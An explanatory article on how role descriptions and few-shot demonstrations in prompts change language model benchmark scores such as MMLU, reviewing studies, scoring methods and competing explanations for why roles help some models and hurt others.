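# How role descriptions and in-context examples change language model benchmark scores, and why they help some models and not others

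## What are role descriptions and demonstrations, and how do they enter a benchmark score?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare such programs. The model receives each question inside a prompt, which is all the text it is given before it responds. Whoever runs the benchmark decides what else the prompt contains. Often it includes a role description, a line that assigns the model an identity, such as "You are an expert in biology". It may also include demonstrations, which are solved questions placed before the one being scored. Neither addition changes the model itself, but either can change its score by several percentage points, raising it for some models and lowering it for others.

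### One question in four prompts

A widely used multiple-choice benchmark is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled from 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, among them law, medicine and elementary mathematics. Here is an invented question in much the same style, in a plain prompt:

```
Answer the following multiple-choice question with one letter.

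Which organelle makes most of a plant cell's ATP at night?
(A) Chloroplast  (B) Mitochondrion  (C) Golgi apparatus  (D) Nucleus
Answer:
```

With a role description:

```
You are an expert in biology.

Answer the following multiple-choice question with one letter.

Which organelle makes most of a plant cell's ATP at night?
(A) Chloroplast  (B) Mitochondrion  (C) Golgi apparatus  (D) Nucleus
Answer:
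```

With two demonstrations:

```
Answer the following multiple-choice questions with one letter.

Which molecule carries amino acids to the ribosome?
(A) DNA  (B) Messenger RNA  (C) Transfer RNA  (D) ATP
Answer: C

Which human blood cells carry oxygen?
(A) Red blood cells  (B) Platelets  (C) Neutrophils  (D) Lymphocytes
Answer: A

Which organelle makes most of a plant cell's ATP at night?
(A) Chloroplast  (B) Mitochondrion  (C) Golgi apparatus  (D) Nucleus
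Answer:
```

And with both:

```
You are an expert in biology.

Answer the following multiple-choice questions with one letter.

Which molecule carries amino acids to the ribosome?
(A) DNA  (B) Messenger RNA  (C) Transfer RNA  (D) ATP
Answer: C

Which human blood cells carry oxygen?
(A) Red blood cells  (B) Platelets  (C) Neutrophils  (D) Lymphocytes
Answer: A

Which organelle makes most of a plant cell's ATP at night?
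(A) Chloroplast  (B) Mitochondrion  (C) Golgi apparatus  (D) Nucleus
Answer:
```

The line that begins "Answer the following" is the instruction. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey that drew on 1,565 papers about prompting, calls this a "directive". Benchmark code stores everything except the test question as a template and inserts each question in turn, so the role description is the same for every question in a subject. Hendrycks and colleagues also fixed five demonstrations per subject, but other evaluations draw a new random set for each test question.

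With chat models, the developer of an application writes a system prompt, a message separate from whatever the user types. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, the company's current guide for programmers, calls this the "developer message" and gives it priority over the user's message. The guide recommends ordering its contents as identity, instructions, examples, and then any background material. A role description usually goes in this message. Demonstrations can go there or in the user's message with the question.

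A prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot, and one with a few is few-shot. The term k-shot gives the exact number, so the third prompt above is two-shot. Measuring the effect of an addition also requires a baseline prompt, which asks the same question without that addition. Any of the other three prompts could be the baseline for the combined prompt, so a reported gain means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

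The baseline prompt sometimes contains a role description too. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, the code the company used to produce many of its published scores until mid-2025, lists the system prompt for each result. For the GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 models, that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." This also gives the model a role, so an experiment in which "expert" scores no better than this baseline has compared two role descriptions, rather than a role description with none.

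### How a response becomes a score

One of the two main ways to read a model's choice uses probabilities. After the prompt's final "Answer:", the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and took the most probable letter as the model's answer, without having the model write anything.

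Suppose that with the plain prompt, a model assigns a probability of 0.41 to option A and 0.38 to option B, the right answer. It gets the question wrong. If a role description shifts the probabilities to 0.39 and 0.42, the model gets it right. If B had started at 0.70, the same shift would not have changed the score. Small shifts in probability therefore change accuracy only on questions where the top options have similar probabilities.

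A variant scores the full text of each option instead of its letter. *Beyond Probabilities* (2024) describes both forms as common in evaluation frameworks. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher mathematics, gives the formula. For a prompt $x$ and an option $y$ made up of $\ell$ tokens, the log-likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

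Each term is the logarithm of a probability, so it is zero or negative, and longer options tend to have lower sums because they have more terms. Dividing the sum by $\ell$ corrects for length. The option with the highest value is the model's answer. Role descriptions and demonstrations change $x$, the text on which the options' probabilities depend, but not the options themselves. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), a study of persona prompts, used a related procedure on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. It appended each of the four letters to the prompt, ran all four texts through the model and kept the letter with the highest average log-likelihood.

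The other way is to let the model write a response and then extract a letter from it. Sometimes a few lines of code search the response for a set phrase. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, reproduces a prompt of this kind that tells the model to finish with "Therefore, the answer is" and a letter in parentheses. Sometimes a language model extracts the letter instead. In one setup in *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), the model answers the question in a few words without seeing the options, and a language model then picks the option closest to that answer.

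The choice of method depends partly on access to the model. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* ranks log-likelihoods for open-weight models but uses generated text for closed ones, because outsiders cannot obtain their probabilities. According to Lambert, generation has been standard since about 2024 for models trained beyond the basic stage. It also resembles ordinary use and, unlike scoring by letter probabilities, lets the model reason before answering.

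The two methods can give different results for the same model on the same question. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the most probable first letter with the choice in the written answer and found mismatch rates above 50%. So a role description may raise a model's score under one method but not the other. With generation, an extractor can also miss a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

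Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. The gain is accuracy with the role description or demonstrations minus accuracy with the baseline prompt, in percentage points. On MMLU, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% with up to five demonstrations. That is a gain of 6.2 points, or roughly 870 more correct answers over the 14,079 test questions. Random guessing would score about 25% on a test with four options, so the demonstrations raised the model's margin over chance by almost half, from 12.7 points to 18.9.

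However, a gain is a net figure. Those 870 answers could mean that 870 wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong, or that 1,500 became right and 630 became wrong. The average is the same in both cases.

### The training behind the model

How a model responds to a role description or a demonstration depends on its training, which has up to three stages.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous quantity of text. They adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting missing or future words. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) explains that a model acquires knowledge of language and of the world through this one task. The result is a base model, which only continues text, so it may well follow a bare exam question with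 another exam question.

Instruction tuning trains the base model to respond to requests. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and usually then on human judgements of which responses are better. After this stage, the model treats a question as a request for an answer and the system prompt as instructions to follow.

Reasoning training is more recent. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to train it to work through a problem at length before it answers. The steps it writes out are called a chain of thought. Older models often produced one only if the prompt asked for it or the demonstrations showed worked solutions, while a reasoning model produces one without either.

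For a base model, "You are an expert in biology" is opening text that makes some continuations more likely, while for an instruction-tuned model it is more like an instruction. A reasoning model may produce a long stretch of working between that line and its answer, which may weaken the line's effect. This weakening is conjecture, and *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (October 2026) still raises the value of roles for such models as an open question.

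### Where the two practices came from

Demonstrations entered evaluation as a substitute for training. Before 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a model to perform a task, training it further on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, and did not change the model's weights. They tested the same model with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt. This established zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot as standard conditions, a few months before the MMLU benchmark appeared.

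Demonstrations were nearly necessary for base models, which continue text, because a series of solved questions shows that an answer comes next and what it looks like. Lambert gives the customary number as five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Instruction tuning removed much of the need for demonstrations, but developers kept using them. By Lambert's account, they were still mixing zero-shot and few-shot tests in mid-2024, and zero-shot became the norm only by early 2025.

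Role descriptions came from users. In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (White, Fu and colleagues, 2023) described 16 reusable kinds of prompt, including the "Persona" pattern. The paper presented a persona as a way to shape what a response looked like, and listed it under output customization with templates and recipes. Error identification was a separate category. An early OpenAI guide, as summarized by the news site OODA Loop, also suggested using a persona in the system prompt to shape responses.

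Claims that roles improve accuracy soon followed. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reported that ChatGPT's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, rose from 53.5% to 63.8% when it was given the role of "an excellent math teacher". An earlier version of Anthropic's prompting guide for its Claude models said that a role could bring "enhanced accuracy" and turn the model into "your virtual domain expert".

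Developers have since become more cautious about roles. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) calls heavy-handed role prompting "often unnecessary" with modern models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says a role focuses "behavior and tone" and uses the word "accuracy" only for examples. OpenAI's *simple-evals* dismisses few-shot and role prompts in benchmarks as "carryovers" from base models and from models that followed instructions less well. Yet OpenAI's programming guide still includes a sample prompt that opens by casting the model as "a world class web developer". None of these pages measures how a role affects a benchmark score, so they are better evidence of what developers recommend than of what works.

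### The puzzle

Neither the role description nor the demonstrations contain the answer to the test question. "You are an expert in biology" provides no facts about biology, and if a model hasn't learned what mitochondria do, two solved questions about transfer RNA and red blood cells won't supply that information. If a benchmark measured only a model's knowledge, neither addition should change the score.

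In the GPT-3 paper, the same prompt change helped GPT-3 and hurt a smaller model. Brown and colleagues rewrote LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and put solved examples in front. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, while the smallest of the eight models in the study lost almost 20%. With a single example, every model did worse than with none. The zero-shot version used a different format, so these differences can't be attributed to the examples alone, but the change was the same for all eight models.

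Brown and colleagues' explanation for the large model was that the examples let it infer that exactly one word should follow, when it might otherwise have continued the sentence. On this reading, the demonstrations taught GPT-3 no vocabulary but brought out an ability it already had, which researchers call elicitation. The researchers left open whether demonstrations can also teach a model something new, and theories still differ on this.

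The MMLU results fit the same reading. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 stayed near 25%, the level of guessing, with or without demonstrations, and only the largest gained from them. The smaller ones may have had too little knowledge for demonstrations to bring out. That would explain why they didn't gain, but not why the smallest model tested on LAMBADA did much worse with demonstrations than without them.

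## Does telling a model it is an expert raise its accuracy?

The first experiments suggested that telling a model it is an expert raises its accuracy, sometimes by ten points or more. Later experiments covered more models and compared each role with no role. Most of these experiments found an average effect close to zero, with gains on some tasks and losses on others.

### The early gains

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, which reported the ten-point gain on AQuA, used more than a one-line role. The researchers told GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, that it was an excellent math teacher and that the user was one of its students. The model replied in character that it would explain things clearly. The researchers sampled several such replies, chose the most immersive one, and put the role and that reply before every question.

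Accuracy rose on 10 of 12 reasoning benchmarks and changed by no more than 0.3 points on the other two, where the model already scored above 97%. The largest gain was on Last Letter, in which the model has to join the last letters of several words. Accuracy there rose from 23.8% to 84.2%. It also rose from 55.2% to 89.4% on Coin Flip, which requires tracking which side of a coin faces up, and from 38.7% to 67.7% on a puzzle about people swapping objects.

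Those three puzzles were also the only benchmarks on which GPT-3.5 didn't write out its reasoning by default. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, with no role, raised the three scores to 53.2%, 98.8% and 73.5%, two of which were higher than the scores with the role. So much of the gain probably came from getting the model to write out its reasoning, and the paper describes role-play as an implicit trigger for chain of thought. That can't be the whole explanation, because the role also helped on AQuA and on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, where the step-by-step request made almost no difference.

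The role text also explained some of the tasks. For Last Letter, it said the "teacher" taught students to make a new word out of last letters, which describes the puzzle, while the baseline prompt had no such description. The AQuA result doesn't have this problem, but the AQuA test set has only 254 questions, so the gain amounts to about 26 more correct answers from one model.

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues tested whether the kind of expert matters in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023). They gave Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, MMLU questions followed by "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" The model scored highest when the persona was an expert in the question's exact subject, lower when the expert was from a related subject, and lowest when the expert was from an unrelated one. This order held in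 all four of MMLU's broad fields, but not in some individual subjects, such as high school macroeconomics, where the model scored close to chance even with the matching expert persona.

However, the experiment had no prompt without a persona. Its comparison condition used "neutral" personas such as "student" and "average person". The results therefore show that a matching expert beats a mismatched one, but not that it beats no role, because the mismatched roles may have lowered the score. Another experiment in the same paper shows how much a role can lower accuracy. ChatGPT described car models in the voice of people of different ages, and an image classifier used the descriptions to identify photographs. The classifier got about 4% right with the two-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% with the 20-year-old's. A role can evidently hold back knowledge that a model has, but this doesn't imply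 that a role can bring out more than the model shows without one.

### 162 roles and no average gain

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison on a large scale in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tested 162 roles, including 112 occupations and 50 relationships such as "mother" or "friend", on 2,410 questions from 26 MMLU subjects. Two of their four prompt templates assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and two assigned it to the person the model was talking to. The models came from four open families: FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

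The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each role changed accuracy compared with asking the question alone, while allowing for differences between models. None of the 162 roles produced a significant improvement. Most also had no significant effect on any given model, though a few lowered accuracy, as "ecologist" did for Mistral.

Models scored 0.4 percentage points higher with roles from the question's domain than with roles from other domains, or about 10 more correct answers in 2,410. Salewski and colleagues found the same order, but such a small difference would rarely matter in practice. For many questions at least one role led to the right answer, but the methods tested for predicting which role would do so were little better than picking one at random.

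The paper's first version, from 2023, was titled *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* and apparently reached a more favourable conclusion. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports that the first version found roles such as "friend" or "teacher" outperformed the generic "helpful assistant". The later version concludes that roles do not improve performance.

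The most likely reason is that the models changed, since Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 came out only in 2024. The choice of comparison may also have mattered, because "helpful assistant" is itself a role. The later version still reports small differences between kinds of role, with work and school relationships scoring slightly higher than occupations and AI roles.

### Three measures of what a role should do

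*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for the effect a persona should have and defines a measure for each. In its notation, $M(p,T)$ is a model's accuracy on task $T$ with persona $p$, and $\varnothing$ stands for no persona.

An expert role should at least do no harm. The expertise advantage is the familiar gain over the baseline:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_M(p,T) = M(p,T) - M(\varnothing,T).$$

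The researchers' standard is that telling a model it is an expert should not lower its accuracy. They don't require it to raise accuracy, because ideally a model would perform at its best without being told.

Details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name or a favourite colour, should not change accuracy. Robustness is the worst result among a set $\mathcal{I}_T$ of such irrelevant personas:

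$$\mathrm{Rob}_M(\mathcal{I}_T,T) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{I}_T} \mathrm{Adv}_M(p,T).$$

If one name costs 1 point, another 2 and a third 9, robustness is −9. The ideal value is zero.

Relevant details should change accuracy in the expected direction, so a persona with a graduate education should outperform one with only primary school. Fidelity compares the expected order of a set of personas $\mathcal{P}$ with the order of their actual scores:

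$$\mathrm{Fid}_M(\mathcal{P}) = \tau\big(\vec{O}_{\text{attr}}(\mathcal{P}),\, \vec{O}_M(\mathcal{P})\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of persona pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six levels of education make 15 pairs, so 12 right and 3 wrong would give $(12-3)/15 = 0.6$. A perfect match gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. High fidelity doesn't mean high accuracy, since a model can achieve it by doing badly whenever the persona is "uneducated".

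The researchers applied these measures to nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 2 and 72 billion weights. The 27 tasks had 21,575 questions on facts, mathematics and reasoning. Some expert roles, such as "expert in biology", stayed the same for a whole task. Gemma-2-27B also read each question and wrote a broad, a focused and a niche role for it, for example "expert in history", "expert in ancient history" and "expert in Minoan civilization".

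### Expert roles mostly did no harm

Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. Because these figures include tasks with no significant difference, they are evidence that roles usually don't lower accuracy, not that they raise it. Llama-3.1-70B with focused roles had the best result, improving on 37% of tasks (10 of 27) and getting worse on none. Gemma-2-27B with niche roles got worse on 22% of tasks (6 of 27) and improved on 11% (3 of 27).

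Across all models and tasks, focused and niche roles raised accuracy significantly, but broad and fixed roles did not. Most people write fixed roles like "You are an expert in biology."

Question-specific roles may also work partly as instructions. One of the 27 tasks asks the model to answer from a passage that contradicts real-world facts. To show Gemma how to write roles, Luz de Araujo and colleagues included a sample role for this task that ends "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". A role like that tells the model how to solve the problem. Expert roles helped or did no harm in every model on this task and on history, but they never helped on physics or engineering.

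Irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst cases. The share of tasks with significant effects ranged from 14% (Qwen2.5-3B with colours) to 59% (Llama-3.1-70B with colours and Llama-3.1-8B with names). The robustness measure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it takes the lowest of 12 noisy results, which will usually be below zero even if names make no difference. But the researchers also found significant losses when they estimated the average effect of names and colours.

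On 3% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, every irrelevant persona in the set did better than no persona. Details such as a favourite colour add no expertise, so an extra sentence in the prompt must sometimes help on its own. This could also explain some of the gains from expert roles.

The accuracy of the largest Llama and Gemma models rose with the education level in the role description in 51% to 88% of tasks, while the smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no clear pattern. On individual tasks, accuracy usually didn't change significantly with how specialized the expertise was or how closely it matched the task. Across all the results combined, each step up raised accuracy by 0.7 points for education, 0.2 for domain match and 0.8 for specialization.

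The researchers tried three remedies. The first added rules to the prompt, including one that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of the answer. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise its answer with one. The third combined the two. Overall, across the nine models, the remedies reduced the expertise advantage and did not improve robustness. They worked only for the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, where robustness moved closer to zero and expert roles remained as useful as before. Even in these two models, fidelity often fell, probably because the first answer anchored the revised one.

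### Roles combined with step-by-step reasoning

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports much larger gains in tests of five OpenAI models and 15 open-weight models on seven benchmarks. Its prompt tells the model that it is an expert in some profession and asks it to use that expertise "to think step-by-step before answering". By the paper's count, the prompt beat both baselines in about two-thirds of cases, by as much as 44 points.

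One baseline was the bare question, and the other added "Let's think step by step". Neither included a role, but the role prompt also worded the request for reasoning differently, which could account for part of a gain. A cleaner comparison in the paper adds only a role to the bare question. All six models tested this way improved on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. On AQuA, three improved, one stayed the same and two lost about a point each. On OpenBookQA, a commonsense test, four of the six got worse.

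The 44-point gain was on AQuA, where Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 67.3%. AQuA questions have five options, so the lower figure is close to the 20% expected from guessing. But the model solved 85% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems with the same baseline prompt, so it seems more likely that the scoring code misread its AQuA answers than that it couldn't do algebra. The code looks for the first piece of text that fits the expected answer format, so a prompt that changes the layout of a response can change the score. Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9% on AQuA in the role of a poet, far below guessing, which suggests the code often found no valid answer.

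The method of choosing roles also favours the role prompts. The researchers listed eight roles: mathematician, physicist, physician, scientist, literacy specialist, engineer, software developer and polymath. They asked each open-weight model 100 times which roles suited a benchmark and tested its two most frequent choices. They tested all eight on three of the smaller OpenAI models. They placed each role before the question, after it, and split around it. The main results give only the best combination of role and placement for each model and benchmark, so they compare the best of up to 24 attempts, which will look good partly by chance, with a single run of each baseline.

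The paper's full results for AQuA show how much this matters. These are the four OpenAI models that the researchers tested on AQuA in the role of a mathematician:

| Model | Bare question | "Let's think step by step" | Mathematician, best placement | Best role and placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.1% | 85.0% | 81.5% | 86.2% (literacy specialist) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76.0% | 71.7% | 65.7% | 78.0% (physician) |
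| GPT-4o | 72.4% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 80.3% (physicist, software developer) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 69.3% | 68.5% | 78.7% (literacy specialist) |

On an algebra test, prompts with the expert mathematician role scored below the better of the two baselines for all four models, wherever the role appeared in the prompt. For GPT-4.1-nano, 23 of the 24 combinations scored below the bare question, and the exception used a physician role. Role prompts did better with GPT-4o-mini, where 20 of the 24 combinations beat both baselines. But the mathematician was the only role that never did, so mathematical expertise is a poor explanation for the gain.

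The placement of the role description could matter more than the role itself. When told it was a literacy specialist, GPT-4.1 scored 82.7% on AQuA with the description before the question, 69.3% with it after, and 61.4% with it split. No placement was best for every model and benchmark, and the paper recommends tuning the placement each time.

In a second version of the method, the models named their own roles instead of using one chosen from eight. GPT-4.1 most often named "mathematics educator" for AQuA. It scored 68.5% with that role, compared with 80.3% when given only the question. The paper reports no significance tests and says that small differences on the smaller datasets do not establish that the method is better.

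### A test with newer models

None of these experiments included reasoning models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five models, several of them reasoning models, on 300 multiple-choice questions about eye medicine. One prompt asked for the best answer and the reasoning behind it. The other first told the model that it was "an ophthalmology expert with advanced knowledge". Each model answered every question three times with each prompt.

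| Model | Without the role | With the role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| o3 | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 83.7% | 82.8% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and four of the five were losses. With 900 responses per prompt, each difference is uncertain by roughly four points either way. A gain of ten points is therefore very unlikely for these models on this material, but the test could have missed a gain of one or two.

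### Why expert answers can look better

People who use expert roles often feel that the answers improve, and on open-ended questions the answers may improve in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

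A simple expert role raised the rating for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the clarity rating from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy stayed at 4.05. When the researchers chose a more detailed role to suit each question, depth rose to 3.92, while clarity fell to 4.55 and accuracy to 4.01. These answers were longer and contained more caveats and technical terms.

That style helped the detailed roles score slightly higher overall on requests for advice, for instance about chest pain, but the prompt without a role did better on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation. Part of the gain in depth may also reflect the judge, since models that grade text tend to favour longer answers. A multiple-choice benchmark scores only the chosen option, so it doesn't measure differences in style or depth.

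## Why do some models gain from a role and others lose?

An average effect near zero can result from a gain in one model and a loss in another. In 2026, two teams of researchers proposed nearly opposite explanations for this. One argues that a role helps if the model knows enough about the expert the role describes, while the other argues that a role interferes with knowledge the model already has.

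### Knowing what the role means

In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose that a role raises accuracy only when the model has a correct idea of the expert and of what that expert knows. If that idea is vague or wrong, the role confuses the model. They call this the persona-related cognitive alignment hypothesis. Larger models usually know more, so they should gain more from a role.

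They tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, along with Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their role named the subject ("You are an expert in the field of anatomy"), and the baseline prompt had no role. These are the results on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 100 questions from each of 30 MMLU subjects:

| Model | Without the role | With the role | Subjects improved | Subjects degraded |
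|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 75.4% | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4% | 76.7% | 16 | 12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8% | 81.0% | 19 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 85.2% | 22 | 4 |
| Llama3-8B | 53.9% | 52.4% | 8 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 46.7% | 19 | 8 |

Within Qwen3, each larger model gains more than the one before it. The trend is weaker on the full MMLU, where scores changed by −0.2, 0, +0.2 and +1.5 points, so only the 32B model gained noticeably.

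That model's results are inconsistent. Its average across the paper's MMLU-Redux subject scores is 82.8% without the role and 83.8% with it, a gain of 1.1 points before rounding rather than 1.8, and slightly less than the 14B model's gain. On the full MMLU, 46 subjects improve and 6 degrade by the subject scores, but 34 improve and 14 degrade according to the paper's summary. The gain is also between 1.1 and 1.3 points in 36 of the 57 subjects, whereas the 14B model's changes range from −4.0 to +6.2. Abstract algebra gains 1.3 points, which is impossible in a single run because the subject has 100 questions and its score can change only by whole points. The scores may be averages over several runs, but until someone explains the discrepancies, the evidence for a size trend above 14B is weak.

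Mistral-7B also fits the hypothesis badly. Without a role, it scored lowest of the six models, yet it improved on as many subjects as Qwen3-14B, while the more knowledgeable Llama3-8B lost accuracy. On the full MMLU, however, Llama3-8B gained 0.7 points, while Mistral-7B improved on 25 subjects and got worse on 25.

Results for single subjects are no more consistent. When given the role of an accounting expert, Qwen3-8B lost 9 points on MMLU-Redux but gained 3.2 on MMLU, even though the two benchmarks share questions. What the model learned about accountants can't explain both results, and sampling error probably explains much of the difference.

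### Does the gain grow with size in other models?

The results in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* include four more series of models. On reading comprehension questions from high school exams, the role prompt's gain over "Let's think step by step" rose with size in three of them:

| Series | Smallest model | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B) | −2.5 | | +11.7 |
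| Granite 3.2 (2B, 8B) | −0.6 | | +1.4 |
| Granite 3.3 (2B, 8B) | −2.2 | | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B) | +4.1 | +1.5 | +3.9 |

On AQuA's algebra problems, by contrast, roles lowered Qwen2.5's scores by 3.2, 5.5 and 5.1 points, from the smallest model to the largest. All these figures use the best of several role prompts, so they make roles look better than they are. Knowledge of a field is unlikely to explain the trend in reading comprehension, because each question comes with a passage that contains the answer.

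Larger models may be harder to disturb. In an experiment reported in *Persona Matters* (2026), researchers steered models towards traits such as "humorous" by changing their internal activations directly instead of adding words to the prompt. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting short answers from 0 to 1, and the average shift in score was 0.172 for Qwen3-4B and 0.021 for Qwen3-32B. Zhuang and colleagues' subject scores on MMLU-Redux show a similar contrast. The role changed them by between −9 and +5 points for the 4B model and between −1 and +3 for the 32B model. If roles mostly disturb small models, losses will shrink with size even if a role never brings out any knowledge. This wouldn't explain a real gain in the 14B model, though, and larger models aren't always stable, since steering gpt-oss-20b towards "evil" lowered its score by 0.443.

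### Three tests of the hypothesis

Zhuang and colleagues report three further tests. In the first, they took seven subjects in which the one-line role had lowered Qwen3-4B's score and used GPT-5.5 to write two longer versions of each role. The longer anatomy roles, for example, list the organ systems an anatomist knows. The one-line roles lowered the score by an average of 5.6 points across the seven subjects, the medium versions by 1.9 and the longest by 0.7.

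This test comes closest to showing cause, because the researchers changed the role and measured accuracy. But they chose those subjects because the short role had done badly there. Some of the low scores were probably due to chance, in which case almost any rewording would have scored closer to the baseline. The longer roles also add vocabulary from the subject, which could help even if the prompt didn't describe an expert.

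The researchers concede that richer roles are also longer and more specific. They argue that if extra cues were the whole explanation, accuracy would rise steadily with length, but on human aging it was 3 points (three questions) lower with the longest role than with the medium one.

The second test looks inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a prediction of the next token. Researchers can apply the same final step to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict at that point. The uncertainty of the prediction at layer $\ell$ is its entropy,

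$$H_\ell = -\sum_v p_\ell(v)\log p_\ell(v),$$

where $p_\ell(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Zhuang and colleagues subtracted the entropy without the role from the entropy with it. In Qwen3-14B the difference stayed near zero, while in the 4B and 8B models it swung widely between layers 20 and 35.

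They interpret the swings as confusion about the role. But a difference near zero could also mean that the role had little effect on the 14B model. Qwen3-8B also had large swings without losing accuracy overall, which is possible because entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, not whether it is right.

The third test compares hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers chose the subject with the largest gain, the one with the largest loss and one with no change. The role shifted the average hidden states in different directions for the first two and hardly at all for the third. This is weak evidence, because the shifts for any two subjects might differ in direction, and a model's answers can't change unless something inside it changes too.

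The entropy and hidden-state results are therefore correlations, and the researchers call their evidence consistent with the hypothesis rather than direct proof. More fundamentally, none of the tests measures how well a model understands a role separately from the scores this understanding is supposed to explain.

Activation patching can test which parts of a model cause a change in its answers. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, applied it to Llama 3.2 1B and two other small models. They asked MMLU questions in roles that differed by one word, such as "good student" and "Asian student", and picked questions the model got right in one role and wrong in the other. They copied activations from the successful run into the failed one, one component at a time. In the 1B model, copying from the early processing layers or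 the middle attention layers did most to restore the right answer. In the first layer, copying at the role word alone did nearly as much as copying at every word.

A single word in a role can change an answer, and researchers can trace how. But on average, negative descriptions shifted the right answer's probability by only about 0.3 percentage points.

### The language of the role

Zhuang and colleagues also translated the role into seven other languages and left the questions in English. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU-Redux fell to 24.9%, about the level of guessing, when the role was in Khmer. The model may process Khmer too poorly to use the role, but mixing languages could also have lowered the score in other ways.

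The Chinese results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. All four Qwen3 models scored lowest with the Chinese role on both benchmarks. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B scored 83.4% with the Chinese role, the same as with no role, and 85.8% with the Japanese role. Qwen3-4B scored higher with the Khmer role (74.6%) than with the Chinese role (73.0%). Qwen3's training data included a lot of Chinese, so it is hard to see why the model would understand "expert in anatomy" better in Khmer.

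Joining all eight versions into one long prompt raised Qwen3-8B from 76.7% to 82.2%, and repeating the English version alone raised it to 81.9%. Each version includes the question, so repeating the prompt apparently repeats the question too. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that when models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt helped in 47 of 70 tests and hurt in none. The proposed reason is that a model reads from left to right, so every word in the second copy can draw on the whole prompt. Much of Qwen3-8B's gain may therefore come from repetition rather than the role. On the full MMLU, however, mixing languages scored 84.7%, compared with 81.2% for repeating English.

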